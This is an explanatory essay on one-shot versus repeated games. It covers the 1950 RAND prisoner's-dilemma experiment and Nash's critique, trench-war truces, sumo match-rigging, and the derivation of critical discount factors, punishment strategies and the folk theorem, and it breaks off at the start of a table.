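# One-Shot and Repeated Games: How to Judge Which Model Fits a Decision

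## What changes when an encounter is repeated

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In a one-shot game, the analyst treats an encounter as if nothing before or after it affects the choices or the payoffs. In a repeated game, the same encounter recurs, and later choices can depend on earlier ones. The same act can have a good result under one model and a bad one under the other, so anyone who applies game theory to a decision must first judge which model fits. For example, a shopkeeper can profit by overcharging a passing tourist but may lose years of business by overcharging a neighbour.

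### The RAND experiment of 1950

In January 1950 two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood, ran an experiment whose interpretation depends on whether the game is treated as one-shot or repeated. RAND had recruited academics after the Second World War to study military strategy. John Nash, a mathematician at Princeton, had just defined what is now called a Nash equilibrium. It is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by departing alone. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, give a quick test, which is whether anyone would want to reconsider if all the players announced their strategies at the same moment. Dresher and Flood wanted to show that an equilibrium would not necessarily be a good forecast of what people do.

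Their subjects were Armen Alchian, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and John Williams, a mathematician at RAND. They played the same game 100 times in a row and communicated nothing except their choices. On each play, each man could cooperate or defect, as the options later came to be called. The payoffs were in pennies.

| Alchian | Williams | Alchian's payoff | Williams's payoff | Times in 100 plays |
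|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | ½ | 1 | 60 |
| cooperates | defects | −1 | 2 | 8 |
| defects | cooperates | 1 | −1 | 18 |
| defects | defects | 0 | ½ | 14 |

Defecting paid Alchian more whatever Williams did. He got 1 instead of ½ if Williams cooperated, and 0 instead of −1 if Williams defected. Defecting also paid Williams more, with 2 instead of 1 if Alchian cooperated and ½ instead of −1 if Alchian defected. Joint defection is therefore the only equilibrium of a single play. *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth, 1993) explains that equilibrium play also requires joint defection in each of the 100 repetitions. That would have earned Alchian $0.00 and Williams $0.50, while steady cooperation would have earned them $0.50 and $1.00. They actually earned $0.40 and $0.65, well above the equilibrium earnings but well below those from steady cooperation.

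According to Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*, Alchian began by expecting both of them to defect, while Williams saw the value of cooperation and started to cooperate. After ten or so plays both were mostly cooperating, but Alchian kept defecting now and then, and Williams would defect on the next play in return. Joint cooperation paid Williams twice as much as it paid Alchian. The essay *fairness vs goodness*, which draws on comments both men wrote as they played, attributes Alchian's defections to his view that a fair result would leave them with about the same total. They cooperated on every play from the 83rd to the 98th. Alchian then defected on the 99th, and both defected on the 100th.

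Dresher and Flood read the result as evidence against the general hypothesis that people choose Nash equilibrium strategies. They thought a cooperative principle of splitting the difference would fit such data better. In *Some Experimental Games* (1958), Flood proposed the same principle for ordinary bargains such as the sale of a used car. He also suggested that people who play the same game many times start near an equilibrium and then try to find a better one.

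### Nash's objection

Nash read a draft and disagreed. The flaw, he wrote, was that the two men had really been playing "one large multimove game". In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, an analyst can just as well treat a run of plays as a sequence of independent games, but here the plays interacted far too much for that. A strategy in the large game is a complete plan that includes how to react to whatever the other player has done so far.

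He then described a pair of such plans. Alchian cooperates until Williams defects, and from then on always defects; Williams does the same towards Alchian. Game theorists now call this plan the grim trigger. Nash judged the pair to be very nearly an equilibrium of the 100-play game, and the payoffs show how nearly. Two players who both follow the grim trigger earn 50 cents and 100 cents. The best departure open to either is to defect on the very last play, when no punishment can follow. It would bring Alchian an extra half cent and Williams an extra cent, which is 1 per cent of what each would earn anyway. In a game with no fixed stopping point, or an endless one in which later payoffs lose value at some rate of interest, Nash wrote, the pair is an equilibrium outright. (This holds if the chance of stopping, or the rate of interest, is low enough.)

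His correction does not by itself rescue the original forecast. The 100-play game still has only one exact equilibrium outcome, defection throughout, because players who know which play is the last can reason back from it to the first. Nash also had to assume that 100 plays are too many for people to reason through in this way, so they will behave roughly as they would if the game had no fixed end, with "a little flurry of aggressiveness at the end". The 99th and 100th plays fit that description well, though he had seen the results before he wrote it. He was more surprised by how much money the two men had passed up.

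The philosopher Brian Skyrms pointed out in 2022 that these few remarks contain several ideas from later theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), he lists the distinction between a fixed and an open end, the equivalence of an uncertain end and an interest rate, the grim trigger, and the idea that limits on human reasoning affect which outcome to expect.

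Nash also proposed a different experiment, in which players would rotate among opponents and nobody would learn what the others had chosen until all the trials were over. He expected quite different results, because this procedure would remove the interaction between trials. Rotation alone might not be enough. If Alchian exploited one opponent, he would face a different one next, but that person might have heard about it. Withholding the information would prevent this. People in such an experiment would play many times, yet every play would be a one-shot game. Which model fits therefore depends on whether anybody's later conduct can respond to the present act, not on how many times someone faces a certain kind of situation.

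Flood printed Nash's comments in his report and added that he and Dresher would not change their interpretation. One pair of players could hardly have settled the disagreement. If each play counts as a separate trial, the equilibrium prediction failed in 86 of 100 trials. If Nash was right, the experiment was a single trial of a much larger game, and its two players played too inefficiently to fit any simple account neatly. Later experimenters applied Nash's point when designing their studies. In 1954 Nash and three co-authors advised against keeping the same players together, because such players are too inclined to treat the whole series as one larger game. The advice has a firm basis in theory. As Roth notes, people who expect to meet again may behave differently even at their first meeting, since what they do then can affect what happens later.

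### Two traders

Soon after Dresher and Flood devised their game, Albert Tucker, Nash's thesis adviser, saw its payoffs on a blackboard at RAND and made up a story about it for a talk to psychologists at Stanford. A prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each of them leniency for a confession. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither confessed than if both did. Any game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma, with "defecting" in place of confessing and "cooperating" in place of staying silent.

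Trade can have the same structure. Suppose two traders exchange goods by post. Each must send a parcel before receiving the other's, and each can deliver honestly or cheat by sending inferior goods. The payoffs per deal are as follows, with the first trader's listed first.

| | Second trader is honest | Second trader cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **First trader is honest** | 75, 75 | 15, 120 |
| **First trader cheats** | 120, 15 | 30, 30 |

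Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) gave their experimental subjects these payoffs in *Facing the Grim Truth*. In a single deal with an honest trader, cheating earns 120 and honesty earns 75. If the other trader cheats, cheating earns 30 and honesty earns 15. Cheating is therefore the dominant choice, meaning that it is better whatever the other trader does. If both cheat, they get 30 each, when they could have had 75 each by both being honest. Because cheating is dominant, joint cheating is also the only Nash equilibrium of the single deal, and a trader who alone switches to honesty drops from 30 to 15.

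When the same two traders deal with each other repeatedly, the deal they repeat is called the stage game. The argument for cheating depended on comparing a trader's two acts while holding the other trader's act fixed. That is sound within one deal, because neither trader can react to a parcel that has not yet arrived, but it fails across a series, where what one trader does today can change what the other does tomorrow.

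Repetition also changes the strategies a trader can choose. In one deal there are two, to be honest or to cheat. With two deals, a strategy has to specify a first act, a second act if the partner was honest, and a second act if the partner cheated, which makes eight possible plans. With three deals there are 128, and with ten the number of plans has more than 300 digits. A few of them are enough to show what happens to the dominant choice. The next table gives one trader's total earnings over ten deals under four plans, against three kinds of partner.

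| Trader's own plan | Partner is always honest | Partner follows the grim trigger | Partner always cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always be honest | 750 | 750 | 150 |
| Always cheat | 1,200 | 390 | 300 |
| Be honest nine times, then cheat | 795 | 795 | 165 |
| Follow the grim trigger | 750 | 750 | 285 |

Always cheating is the best reply to a partner who is always honest, and also to one who always cheats. Neither partner reacts to what the trader does, so the series is just the single deal played ten times. Against a partner who follows the grim trigger, a trader who always cheats makes 120 once and then 30 nine times, or 390 in total, while an honest trader makes 750. No plan in the table is best against all three partners. Cheating is therefore not dominant in the series, although it was in the single deal, and a trader now has to judge how the partner will respond.

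Repetition makes honesty possible but not certain. If both traders plan to cheat in every deal whatever happens, neither can gain by changing their own plan alone, even though they will meet again. Always cheating is therefore an equilibrium of the series, just as cheating was of the single deal.

The third row of the table shows the most profitable plan against the grim trigger, which is to be honest for nine deals and cheat in the tenth. As with Alchian and Williams on their last plays, no later round remains in which to punish the cheater, so the plan depends on knowing which deal is the last. Most commercial relationships have no end date known in advance. Game theorists describe an open-ended relationship with a continuation probability, δ (delta), which is the chance that another round follows the present one. If δ is 0.9, each deal has a one in ten chance of being the last, and a series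 lasts ten deals on average, but the traders never know in advance which deal will be the last.

δ can also represent impatience, an equivalence Skyrms found in Nash's remark about interest. A trader who is certain of a next deal but values its proceeds at nine tenths of today's money should weigh it exactly as a patient trader who sees a one-in-ten risk that it won't happen. When δ is zero, later deals count for nothing and the one-shot analysis is complete. As δ rises, they count for more, and for these two traders honesty can be an equilibrium once δ reaches one half, a threshold known as the critical δ.

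Whether a real decision resembles the single deal or the series depends on facts that a payoff table for one encounter leaves out. It makes sense to check them in the order below, because an early answer can make the later questions unnecessary. For example, if honesty already gives the highest payoff within one encounter, future encounters aren't needed to deter cheating.

1. What does each side get from this one encounter under every combination of choices?
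2. How likely is a further encounter, and does its value outweigh the gain from cheating now?
3. Do the people involved know which encounter will be the last?
4. Who finds out what each of them did, and how accurately?
5. What will those people infer about how each of them is likely to act in future?

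## Describing one encounter and its links to others

An analyst first writes down who chooses, what options they have, and the payoffs from each combination of choices before anyone reacts to it. Game theorists label the two traders' payoffs T (temptation, 120), R (reward, 75), P (punishment, 30) and S (the sucker's payoff, 15). A prisoner's dilemma requires T > R > P > S. For repeated play, they usually also require R to exceed the average of T and S, so that partners can't do better by taking turns cheating each other than by cooperating. The traders' payoffs narrowly meet this condition, since the average of T and S is 67.5.

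The payoffs for one encounter must leave out the partner's later reaction. If a trader lowers his payoff for cheating from 120 to 60 because he will lose a customer, and then subtracts that loss again when he considers the future, he has counted it twice. The analyst therefore records separately whether anyone's later choices can depend on what happens now.

People may use a long relationship to explain conduct that is already worthwhile within one encounter, or they may treat an encounter as a single event when the parties are responding to what happened in others. Scholars still dispute whether a repeated game is needed to explain the informal truces of the First World War. In sumo wrestling, the results of repeat meetings point to bargains that nobody could have detected from one bout.

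### Truces in the trenches

Tony Ashworth, a British sociologist, reconstructed daily life on the Western Front from diaries, letters and memoirs that covered almost all of the 57 British divisions. According to Pan Macmillan's synopsis of his book, *Trench Warfare 1914-18*, small-scale fighting took up 90 per cent of soldiers' time in combat and left them choices that the great battles did not. They often chose restraint. Some truces covered one hour of the morning, or a spot that snipers on both sides treated as out of bounds. Elsewhere the artillery fired at the same target at the same time every day, so that the men opposite knew when to keep clear. Northcott and Alexandrova report in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much* (2015) that Ashworth estimated truces existed about a quarter of the time, and that they arose overwhelmingly between non-elite units.

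In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod interpreted this history as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. His players are battalions of about a thousand men, and each can shoot to kill or shoot so as to do no damage. Both battalions prefer mutual restraint to mutual killing. But Axelrod reasons that doing damage is better for a battalion in the short run, whatever the other side does, because weakening the enemy improves its chances if commanders order a major battle in the sector. With these payoffs, a single encounter should end with both sides shooting to kill. He argues that restraint became possible because the same units faced each other for long periods and could respond to each other's conduct.

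Several details fit his account. Soldiers punished breaches of a truce, often firing two or three shots for each one they received. German snipers fired at a cottage wall until they cut a hole in it, which showed the British what they could do if provoked. Battalions rotated out of the line about every eight days, and the departing men explained the local understandings to their replacements. The truces broke down when headquarters began ordering frequent raids on enemy trenches. Senior officers could not tell who was aiming to miss, but a raid produced either prisoners or casualties, so nobody could fake one.

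In *Methodology as ideology* (2008), Andrew Gelman, a statistician and political scientist at Columbia University, rejects the payoffs in Axelrod's example. He argues that soldiers held their fire because doing so immediately reduced their own risk, since a man who shoots reveals his position and may draw return fire. If soldiers had no short-term motive to shoot, he wrote in a passage that Marginal Revolution quoted in *No Prisoner's Dilemma on the Western Front* (2005), then "cooperation is completely natural and requires no special explanation". He thinks the shooting needs explaining instead, and in a post on the political science site Good Authority he argues that commanders had to manipulate the situation to get soldiers to fire. He credits the political scientist Joanne Gowa with making the same point in 1986.

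Axelrod and Gelman disagree partly because they describe the encounter differently. In Axelrod's account, the gain from shooting goes to a whole battalion, and only if a major battle follows. In Gelman's, the danger falls at once on the man who shoots. A soldier could therefore have good reason not to fire even if his battalion would benefit from the damage. The length of a round matters too. If a round lasts a day, return fire is part of the payoff from shooting, as in Gelman's account, but if it lasts a minute, return fire is the enemy's next move. To the extent that the danger in shooting comes from return fire, restraint still depends on the enemy's reaction, even though that reaction comes within seconds.

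Becchetti, Salustri and Solferino (2026), in *Hierarchical Incentives and the Evolution of Local Cooperation in Wartime*, assume different payoffs. In their model, after long contact, a unit does better to keep a truce than to attack an enemy who is keeping it, but does better to fight than to be the only side taking losses. Game theorists call this structure a stag hunt. The three accounts imply different things about a single encounter.

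| Account | Best choice if the enemy holds fire | Best choice if the enemy shoots | Outcome of one encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axelrod | Shoot | Shoot | Fighting |
| Gelman | Hold fire | Hold fire | Truce |
| Becchetti and colleagues | Hold fire | Shoot | Truce or fighting, depending on what each side expects |

Becchetti and colleagues add a penalty that commanders impose on units that keep a truce. In their model, truces collapse once this penalty exceeds the amount by which a unit prefers a shared truce to a one-sided attack. Units meet at random, so none can reward or punish a familiar enemy.

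A penalty can also turn Gelman's game into Axelrod's. Suppose a unit gets 10 from a shared truce, 8 from shooting at a passive enemy, 3 from holding fire while the enemy shoots, and 2 when both sides shoot. Holding fire is better whatever the enemy does. If headquarters imposes a penalty of 4 for holding fire, a shared truce is worth 6 and holding fire under attack is worth −1. Shooting is then better whatever the enemy does, but both sides still prefer a truce to fighting. That is a prisoner's dilemma, and continued contact between the same two units could now sustain a truce that would fail in a single encounter. So Gelman could be right about what soldiers wanted, and Axelrod about the game they played under orders.

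All three accounts allow for truces, so the existence of truces can't settle which is right. Better evidence would come from units that were safe from return fire and out of their commanders' sight. If such units still shot to kill, doing damage was worth something in itself, as Axelrod supposes. If they mostly didn't, that would support Gelman's account. Unordered shooting should also have increased where soldiers expected a major battle soon, if Axelrod is right about why damage was worth doing. The artillery comes closest to a test, since the enemy could hardly reach it. Gunners had less interest in the truces, and the infantry gave them delicacies and asked them not to start trouble. But gunners also had orders to fire, so their conduct fits either account.

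The warnings and reprisals count somewhat in Axelrod's favour, because soldiers had little reason to deter an enemy who had no reason to shoot, though orders from above could have supplied that reason. Northcott and Alexandrova object that his argument for the payoffs is brief and informal, and that other games might fit the same history. They also note that elite and non-elite units had different attitudes and incentives, which makes a single payoff table for the whole front doubtful. Seiyama (2018), in *How Was the Cooperative Relationship in Trench Warfare Brought about*, points out that snipers and gunners still attacked occasionally and that both sides contained the retaliation. Neither fact fits the usual assumption that both sides always answered in kind. The soldiers clearly responded to what the enemy had done before, so their encounters were linked, but it remains open whether they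 needed that link to hold their fire.

### Exchanged wins in sumo

Duggan and Levitt (2002), in *Winning Isn't Everything*, found evidence that many bouts among Japan's elite sumo wrestlers were parts of longer bargains, though a spectator would naturally treat each bout as a single contest. Each wrestler fights 15 bouts in each of six tournaments a year. Eight wins guarantee a rise in the rankings, which determine pay and privileges, and seven bring a fall. A typical win is worth about three places, but the eighth is worth about eleven. A wrestler who enters the last day with seven wins and seven losses therefore stands to gain far more from a win than an opponent who already has eight wins would lose from a defeat.

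The two economists analysed almost every official top-level bout from January 1989 to January 2000, more than 32,000 bouts. If all the wrestlers were equally good and every bout was honest, 19.6 per cent would finish a tournament with seven wins and the same share with eight. The actual figures were 12.2 per cent and 26.0 per cent. On the final day, wrestlers who needed one more win to reach eight won about 25 percentage points more often than expected. The excess was about 15 points a day earlier, and there was none on day 11. If one wrestler throws an even bout, the other's chance of winning rises from 50 to 100 per cent, so if rigging explains the whole 25-point excess, wrestlers rigged half of these final-day bouts.

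Effort might explain it instead, since a man with more at stake may fight harder. The next meeting between the same two men helps to separate the explanations. A wrestler who had won when he needed to then did about 10 points worse against that opponent than in the meetings before and after, while a wrestler who had lost when he needed the win showed no such dip. A returned favour would produce this pattern, whereas extra effort in one bout would not make a man underperform in the next, and certainly not only if he had won.

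The excess also disappeared in three tournaments held while the press was reporting allegations of match-rigging, and against opponents who were in contention for prizes. Two former wrestlers had named 29 men as corrupt and 14 as clean. When two of the accused men met, the one who needed the win did 26 points better than he otherwise would, while bouts involving a man named as clean showed no significant excess.

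Wrestlers who threw bouts probably received more than favours in return. A wrestler who throws an even bout with a typical win at stake gives up one and a half places on average, so he only breaks even if his opponent later throws an ordinary bout for him. Duggan and Levitt estimate that wrestlers returned only about two thirds of the extra wins at the next meeting. Rumours suggest that cash made up the difference, but the data contain no evidence on that.

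A wrestler who has been given a win could fight honestly next time instead of returning the favor. The prospect of further deals with the same opponent might deter him, but pairs who had met more often in the previous year did not rig more bouts, and wrestlers in the last year of their careers did only slightly worse when they needed a win, a difference that could be chance. The evidence is stronger for the stables where wrestlers live and train. A wrestler who needed a win against another stable was significantly more likely to get it if men from the two stables had done well in other such bouts against each other. Stable-masters have great influence over their wrestlers and benefit from the wrestlers' rank, so the lasting relationship may have been between stables.

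### When repetition adds nothing

The bargain works only because the eighth win is worth more to one wrestler than to the other. If every win were worth three places, two equally matched wrestlers would gain nothing by swapping wins over two bouts. Each would collect three places, the same as he would expect from two honest bouts.

Two-player zero-sum games are the exception that Nash allowed when he criticised the RAND experiment. In such a game, each player can secure a certain average payoff whatever the other does, and the two amounts add up to zero. Suppose two people each show a coin, and one wins a penny from the other if the coins match and loses a penny if they differ. Someone who chooses heads or tails at random, with equal chances, expects to break even against any opponent. Both can do this in every round without looking at the past, so neither can expect to gain over a hundred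 rounds. Threats are useless, because each player is already trying to do the other as much harm as possible. One player loses exactly what the other gains from a concession, so no exchange of concessions leaves both better off. The past matters only if someone plays badly, for example by favouring heads, and the opponent notices.

The exception holds for two players whose interests are completely opposed, but it can fail when others are involved. Wrestlers compete for a limited number of high ranks, yet two of them can gain together at the expense of the rest. Whether the exception applies also depends on whose payoffs the analyst uses. Axelrod describes the First World War as approximately zero-sum between the nations. The Allied command counted equal losses as a net gain because it expected Germany's strength to run out first. Generals who reasoned this way had no reason to want a truce,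 however long the war lasted, but two battalions facing each other could both benefit from one.

Repetition also adds nothing if nobody can base a later choice on an earlier one. Suppose the two traders each pack ten parcels in January and a carrier delivers them all in December. Neither learns how the other behaved until all the choices are made, so each gains more by cheating in every deal. Nash's proposed experiment with rotating opponents would also have prevented players from basing later choices on earlier ones. Raids nearly had the same effect at the front. The same battalions still faced each other, but headquarters decided when to attack and on what scale, so soldiers could no longer reliably answer restraint with restraint.

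If the traders open each parcel before they pack the next, the second deal can depend on the first. Cheating an honest partner still brings an extra 45 today, but each trader now has to compare that gain with what cheating may lose them in later deals.

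## Weighing the gain from cheating now against the later loss

Suppose both traders follow the grim trigger and one of them is deciding whether to cheat today. If he stays honest, he earns 75 today, 75 in the next deal if it takes place, and so on. The next deal takes place with probability δ and the one after it with probability δ², so he can expect to earn

75 + 75δ + 75δ² + … = 75/(1 − δ).

If he cheats, he earns 120 today. His partner then cheats in every later deal, and his best reply is to cheat as well, which brings 30 each time. He can expect

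120 + 30δ + 30δ² + … = 120 + 30δ/(1 − δ).

Honesty yields at least as much as cheating when 75/(1 − δ) ≥ 120 + 30δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 75 ≥ 120 − 90δ, so δ must be at least 0.5.

Comparing the two streams deal by deal gives the same result. Cheating gains 45 once and loses 45 in every later deal. The expected number of later deals is δ/(1 − δ), which is one when δ is 0.5 and nine when δ is 0.9. Cheating therefore pays only if the trader expects less than one further deal.

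As Duffy and colleagues point out, a trader who should be honest in the first deal should be honest in all of them, because δ stays the same and he faces the same comparison each time. The plan of cheating at the end, which was best in a series of exactly ten deals, no longer applies. The calculation assumes that he cares only about average earnings. A trader who dislikes risk needs a somewhat higher δ to stay honest, because cheating brings a certain gain today. With these payoffs, though, only an implausibly cautious trader would cheat at a δ of 0.67.

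The traders must also be willing to carry out the threat. Slantchev (2004), in *Game Theory*, shows that they may not be if each trader's plan reacts only to the other's cheating. A trader who has just cheated an honest partner then has nothing to punish, so his plan tells him to be honest in the next deal, where he would earn 15 instead of 30. His partner, expecting that honesty, would rather overlook the offence than end cooperation for good whenever δ is above 0.5, which is the same range in which the threat is supposed to prevent cheating.

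The remedy is for both traders to cheat forever once either has cheated. Each then expects the other to cheat, so cheating is the best reply. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if every player's plan is still a best reply after any history, including histories that the plans would never produce. With this change, the grim trigger is subgame perfect for any δ of at least 0.5.

### The general threshold

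The same comparison works for any prisoner's dilemma. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, measure payoffs in units of what mutual cooperation adds to each round, R − P, which is 45 for the traders. The extra gain from cheating an honest partner, T − R, is also 45. Dividing the second figure by the first gives g, which is 1 here. Cheating gains g once and loses 1 in each later round, so cooperation can last when δ/(1 − δ) is at least g. Rearranged, this is

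critical δ = g/(1 + g).

The critical δ changes with the payoffs. If inspection of parcels cut the temptation from 120 to 90, g would fall to one third and the critical δ to 0.25. If the traders had other business that left each with 60 per deal after a breakdown instead of 30, they would have less to lose from one, so g would rise to 3 and the critical δ to 0.75. Concern for the partner also lowers the threshold, to about 0.44 for a trader who values each unit his partner earns at a tenth of one of his own.

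Below the critical δ, no threat can make steady honesty an equilibrium, because the worst a partner can do to a cheat is to cheat him for ever. Some cooperation may still survive. Suppose δ is 0.4 and the traders agree to take turns cheating, one in odd-numbered deals and the other in even-numbered ones. They also agree that both will cheat permanently if either breaks the pattern. The trader whose turn it is to be cheated can expect 75 from the whole series if he goes along and 50 if he refuses. With these payoffs, the arrangement can last whenever δ is at least one sixth. It earns the pair less in total than steady honesty would, but more than constant cheating.

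### Doubt about the other trader

The critical δ is the lowest δ at which honesty is a best reply to a partner who is certain to follow the grim trigger. A real trader seldom has that certainty. Under this strategic uncertainty, he may worry about being the only honest one.

Suppose δ is 0.75 and the partner either follows the grim trigger or always cheats. The trader's expected earnings over the series are as follows.

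| Trader's own plan | Partner follows the grim trigger | Partner always cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the grim trigger | 300 | 105 |
| Always cheat | 210 | 120 |

A trader who follows the grim trigger earns 90 more than he would by always cheating if his partner also follows it, and 15 less if his partner doesn't. The possible loss is small because the trader is cheated only once before he stops being honest. If p is the probability that the partner follows the grim trigger, honesty is worth trying when 90p is at least 15(1 − p), which is when p is at least 1/7.

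This required belief falls quickly as δ rises. The trader has to be certain of his partner at a δ of 0.5, but needs to be only 60 per cent confident at 0.55, 40 per cent at 0.6 and 4 per cent at 0.9.

Game theorists use an even chance as a benchmark. They call a strategy risk-dominant if it is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to follow either of the two. To find the δ at which cooperation reaches that standard, the analyst needs a second quantity, ℓ, the loss from cooperating when the other defects. It is P − S, again divided by R − P, which for the traders is 15/45, or one third. Cooperation is risk-dominant when

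δ ≥ (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ).

For the traders this is 4/7, or about 0.57. It is always higher than the critical δ, because ℓ is always positive.

The critical δ does not depend on ℓ. If a cheated trader lost 60 on the deal instead of earning 15, honesty could still be an equilibrium from δ = 0.5 upwards. But ℓ would be 2, cooperation would be risk-dominant only from δ = 0.75, and a trader at that δ would need to believe the chance of a trustworthy partner was at least one half instead of one in seven. Blonski and Spagnolo, in *Prisoners' Other Dilemma*, object that standard models of cartels and informal contracts ignore what a player gets when cheated. They find that, over a significant range of payoffs and discount factors, every cooperative equilibrium is risk-dominated. Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011), in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, start instead from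 general principles that a rule for choosing among equilibria should satisfy, and also arrive at a threshold strictly above the standard one. *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) argues that if the players can talk first, the effect of ℓ depends on whether the talk removes their doubts about each other.

Risk dominance compares only two of infinitely many plans and assumes the partner is equally likely to follow either, which the theory does not justify. Someone who knows a partner's record should use it to estimate the chance of cooperation instead, and compare that estimate with the required belief of one in seven, or the equivalent figure for the relevant δ.

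### Milder punishments

The grim trigger gives the lowest threshold because it is the harshest response available. But a single mistake ends cooperation for good, and both traders would then want to abandon the punishment and go back to earning 75. If they expect to do so, the threat deters cheating less.

A more moderate plan is for both traders to cheat for a fixed number of deals after an offence and then return to honesty. One deal of punishment is never enough, because the cheat gains 45 today and loses 45 in the next deal, which may not happen. With two deals of punishment he loses 45δ + 45δ², which covers the gain once δ reaches 0.62. Longer punishments bring the threshold closer to 0.5.

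Tit-for-tat is another well-known plan. A player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. If a trader cheats a tit-for-tat partner once and then returns to honesty, he is punished for one deal. In that deal he is honest while his partner cheats, so he earns 15 instead of 75. He loses 60, compared with 45 if both had cheated, so one deal of punishment can be enough to deter him. The threshold is the 45 he gains by cheating divided by the 60 he loses, or 0.75.

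| Response to cheating | What the cheat loses | Lowest δ at which honesty pays |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 45 in every later deal | 0.50 |
| Both cheat for three deals | 45 in each of the next three | 0.54 |
| Both cheat for two deals | 45 in each of the next two | 0.62 |
| Tit-for-tat | 60 in the next deal | 0.75 |
| Both cheat for one deal | 45 in the next deal | None below 1 |

Tit-for-tat has a weakness that the table leaves out. If two traders both follow it and one cheats, they take turns cheating each other indefinitely. If δ is above 0.75, the victim would do better to overlook the offence than to retaliate, while below 0.75 the threat of retaliation is too weak to deter cheating. Slantchev finds that in a similar game tit-for-tat is subgame perfect at only one value of δ. For these traders it isn't subgame perfect at any value, because after a deal in which both cheated, a trader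 whose δ is high enough for tit-for-tat to deter him would gain by being honest once.

Magazinnik's *Repeated Games* describes a repaired version of tit-for-tat that Milgrom, North and Weingast proposed in 1990. A player punishes a defection only if he himself cooperated in the round before it. The offender therefore accepts one round of punishment without retaliating, and then both cooperate again. An offender who refuses faces another round of punishment. For the traders, this plan deters cheating from 0.75 upwards, as tit-for-tat does, and both would be willing to carry it out. Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, in *It's Payback Time*, suggest another relative of tit-for-tat, called Payback, which players can also sustain in equilibrium.

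The choice among these plans depends on how patient the traders are and how often mistakes happen. A short punishment is enough to deter patient traders, and they have good reason to prefer one if parcels sometimes get lost in the post, which looks like cheating. Only a very long punishment will deter traders whose δ is only just above 0.5, so an accident ends their relationship.

### Estimating δ

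Economists can rarely observe δ outside the laboratory, which Dal Bó and Fréchette give as one reason for studying repeated games by experiment. A rough estimate is often good enough, though, because the question is usually whether δ is above or below a threshold. In *repeated games*, Crosetto uses δ to account for impatience, the risk of an early end and the interest rate, and Magazinnik adds inflation and the chance that the game or the players' preferences will change.

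The chance of another deal is easiest to estimate from turnover. If relationships of a certain kind last N deals on average, and are equally likely to end after each deal, that chance is 1 − 1/N. An average of five deals gives 0.8 and an average of two gives 0.5. The next step is to multiply this chance by today's value of a unit of money due at the next deal.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a trader loses a fifth of his partners each year and values 100 now as much as 110 in a year. If he deals with each partner once a year, δ is 0.8 × 100/110, or about 0.73. δ would be higher if they dealt more often.

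| Time between deals | δ | Can steady honesty be an equilibrium? | Is honesty risk-dominant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.97 | Yes | Yes |
| One year | 0.73 | Yes | Yes |
| Two years | 0.53 | Yes | No |
| Three years | 0.38 | No | No |

The two people are equally patient and equally likely to stay in business in every row. So besides knowing that a relationship is "long-term", we need to know how often the two people deal with each other. A supplier of office paper and a builder of warehouses may both keep their clients for ten years, but the builder may see each client only twice in that time.

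Under a contract, δ varies from deal to deal. Suppose a contract covers twelve monthly deals and the parties may then renew it on the same terms. The next deal is almost certain until the twelfth, when any further deal depends on renewal. A single δ describes this poorly, but the trader can still count the deals he expects after the present one and compare that number with g. If the chance of renewal is 60 per cent each time, he can expect 18 more deals, leaving interest aside, and cheating in the twelfth deal would be foolish. If it is 5 per cent, he can expect only 0.6, and cheating pays. When g is 1, the break-even chance is one in thirteen. Long contracts can therefore keep people honest even when renewal is fairly unlikely, because each renewal brings so many deals. A contract that nobody can renew has a known last round, which is a different problem.

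An analyst also has to estimate δ separately for each side, because both values must be above the threshold for honesty to hold. A trader who plans to retire next month has a low δ, even if his partner plans to continue for many years.

### The folk theorem

When δ is high enough to sustain honesty, it can also sustain many other patterns of behaviour. The general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew a version of it in the 1950s, before anyone had published it.

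Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, proved a form of the folk theorem that applies directly to the traders. If a pattern of play gives every player a higher average payoff than some Nash equilibrium of the stage game does, and the players are patient enough, then the repeated game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with these higher average payoffs.

The proof uses a version of the grim trigger. Everyone follows the pattern until somebody departs from it, and from then on they all play the stage-game equilibrium. A trader who departs can earn at most 120 in one deal and 30 in each deal after that, so his weighted average per deal is at most 120(1 − δ) + 30δ. This average falls towards 30 as δ approaches 1. If a pattern gives him more than 30 per deal, he therefore earns more by following it than by departing once δ is high enough. For a pattern worth 40 per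 deal, a δ of 0.89 is enough.

Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, extended the result to harsher punishments. Their lower limit is the smallest payoff the other players can force on a player who responds as well as possible. For the traders this is again 30, because a trader can always answer cheating with cheating, but in many games it is lower than any equilibrium payoff of the one-shot game. Such harsh punishments can also hurt the punisher. A seller might flood the market to ruin a rival, for example, and lose money too. It is then harder to explain why anyone would carry out the punishment. In earlier theories, players who refused to punish were punished themselves, as were players who refused to punish them, and so on. This works for perfectly patient players, but it can fail when players discount the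 future, because each punishment may need to last longer than the one before and distant losses count for little.

In Fudenberg and Maskin's solution for two players, both hold down each other's payoffs for a set number of rounds and then return to the original pattern. If either departs from the punishment, it starts over, so completing it is the quickest way back to the good payoffs.

With three or more players, the theorem needs a further condition. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which three players always receive identical payoffs. Any two of them can hold the third to zero, but no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the players an average payoff below one quarter, however patient they are, because rewarding the punishers would also reward the offender. If the players' payoffs can vary separately, the group can give the punishers a slightly higher payoff afterwards, and the theorem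 holds.

The theorem's generality is also its main drawback. When δ is 0.9, each of the following patterns is an equilibrium for the two traders if any departure from it leads to permanent cheating.

| Pattern | First trader's average per deal | Second trader's average per deal |
|---|---|---|
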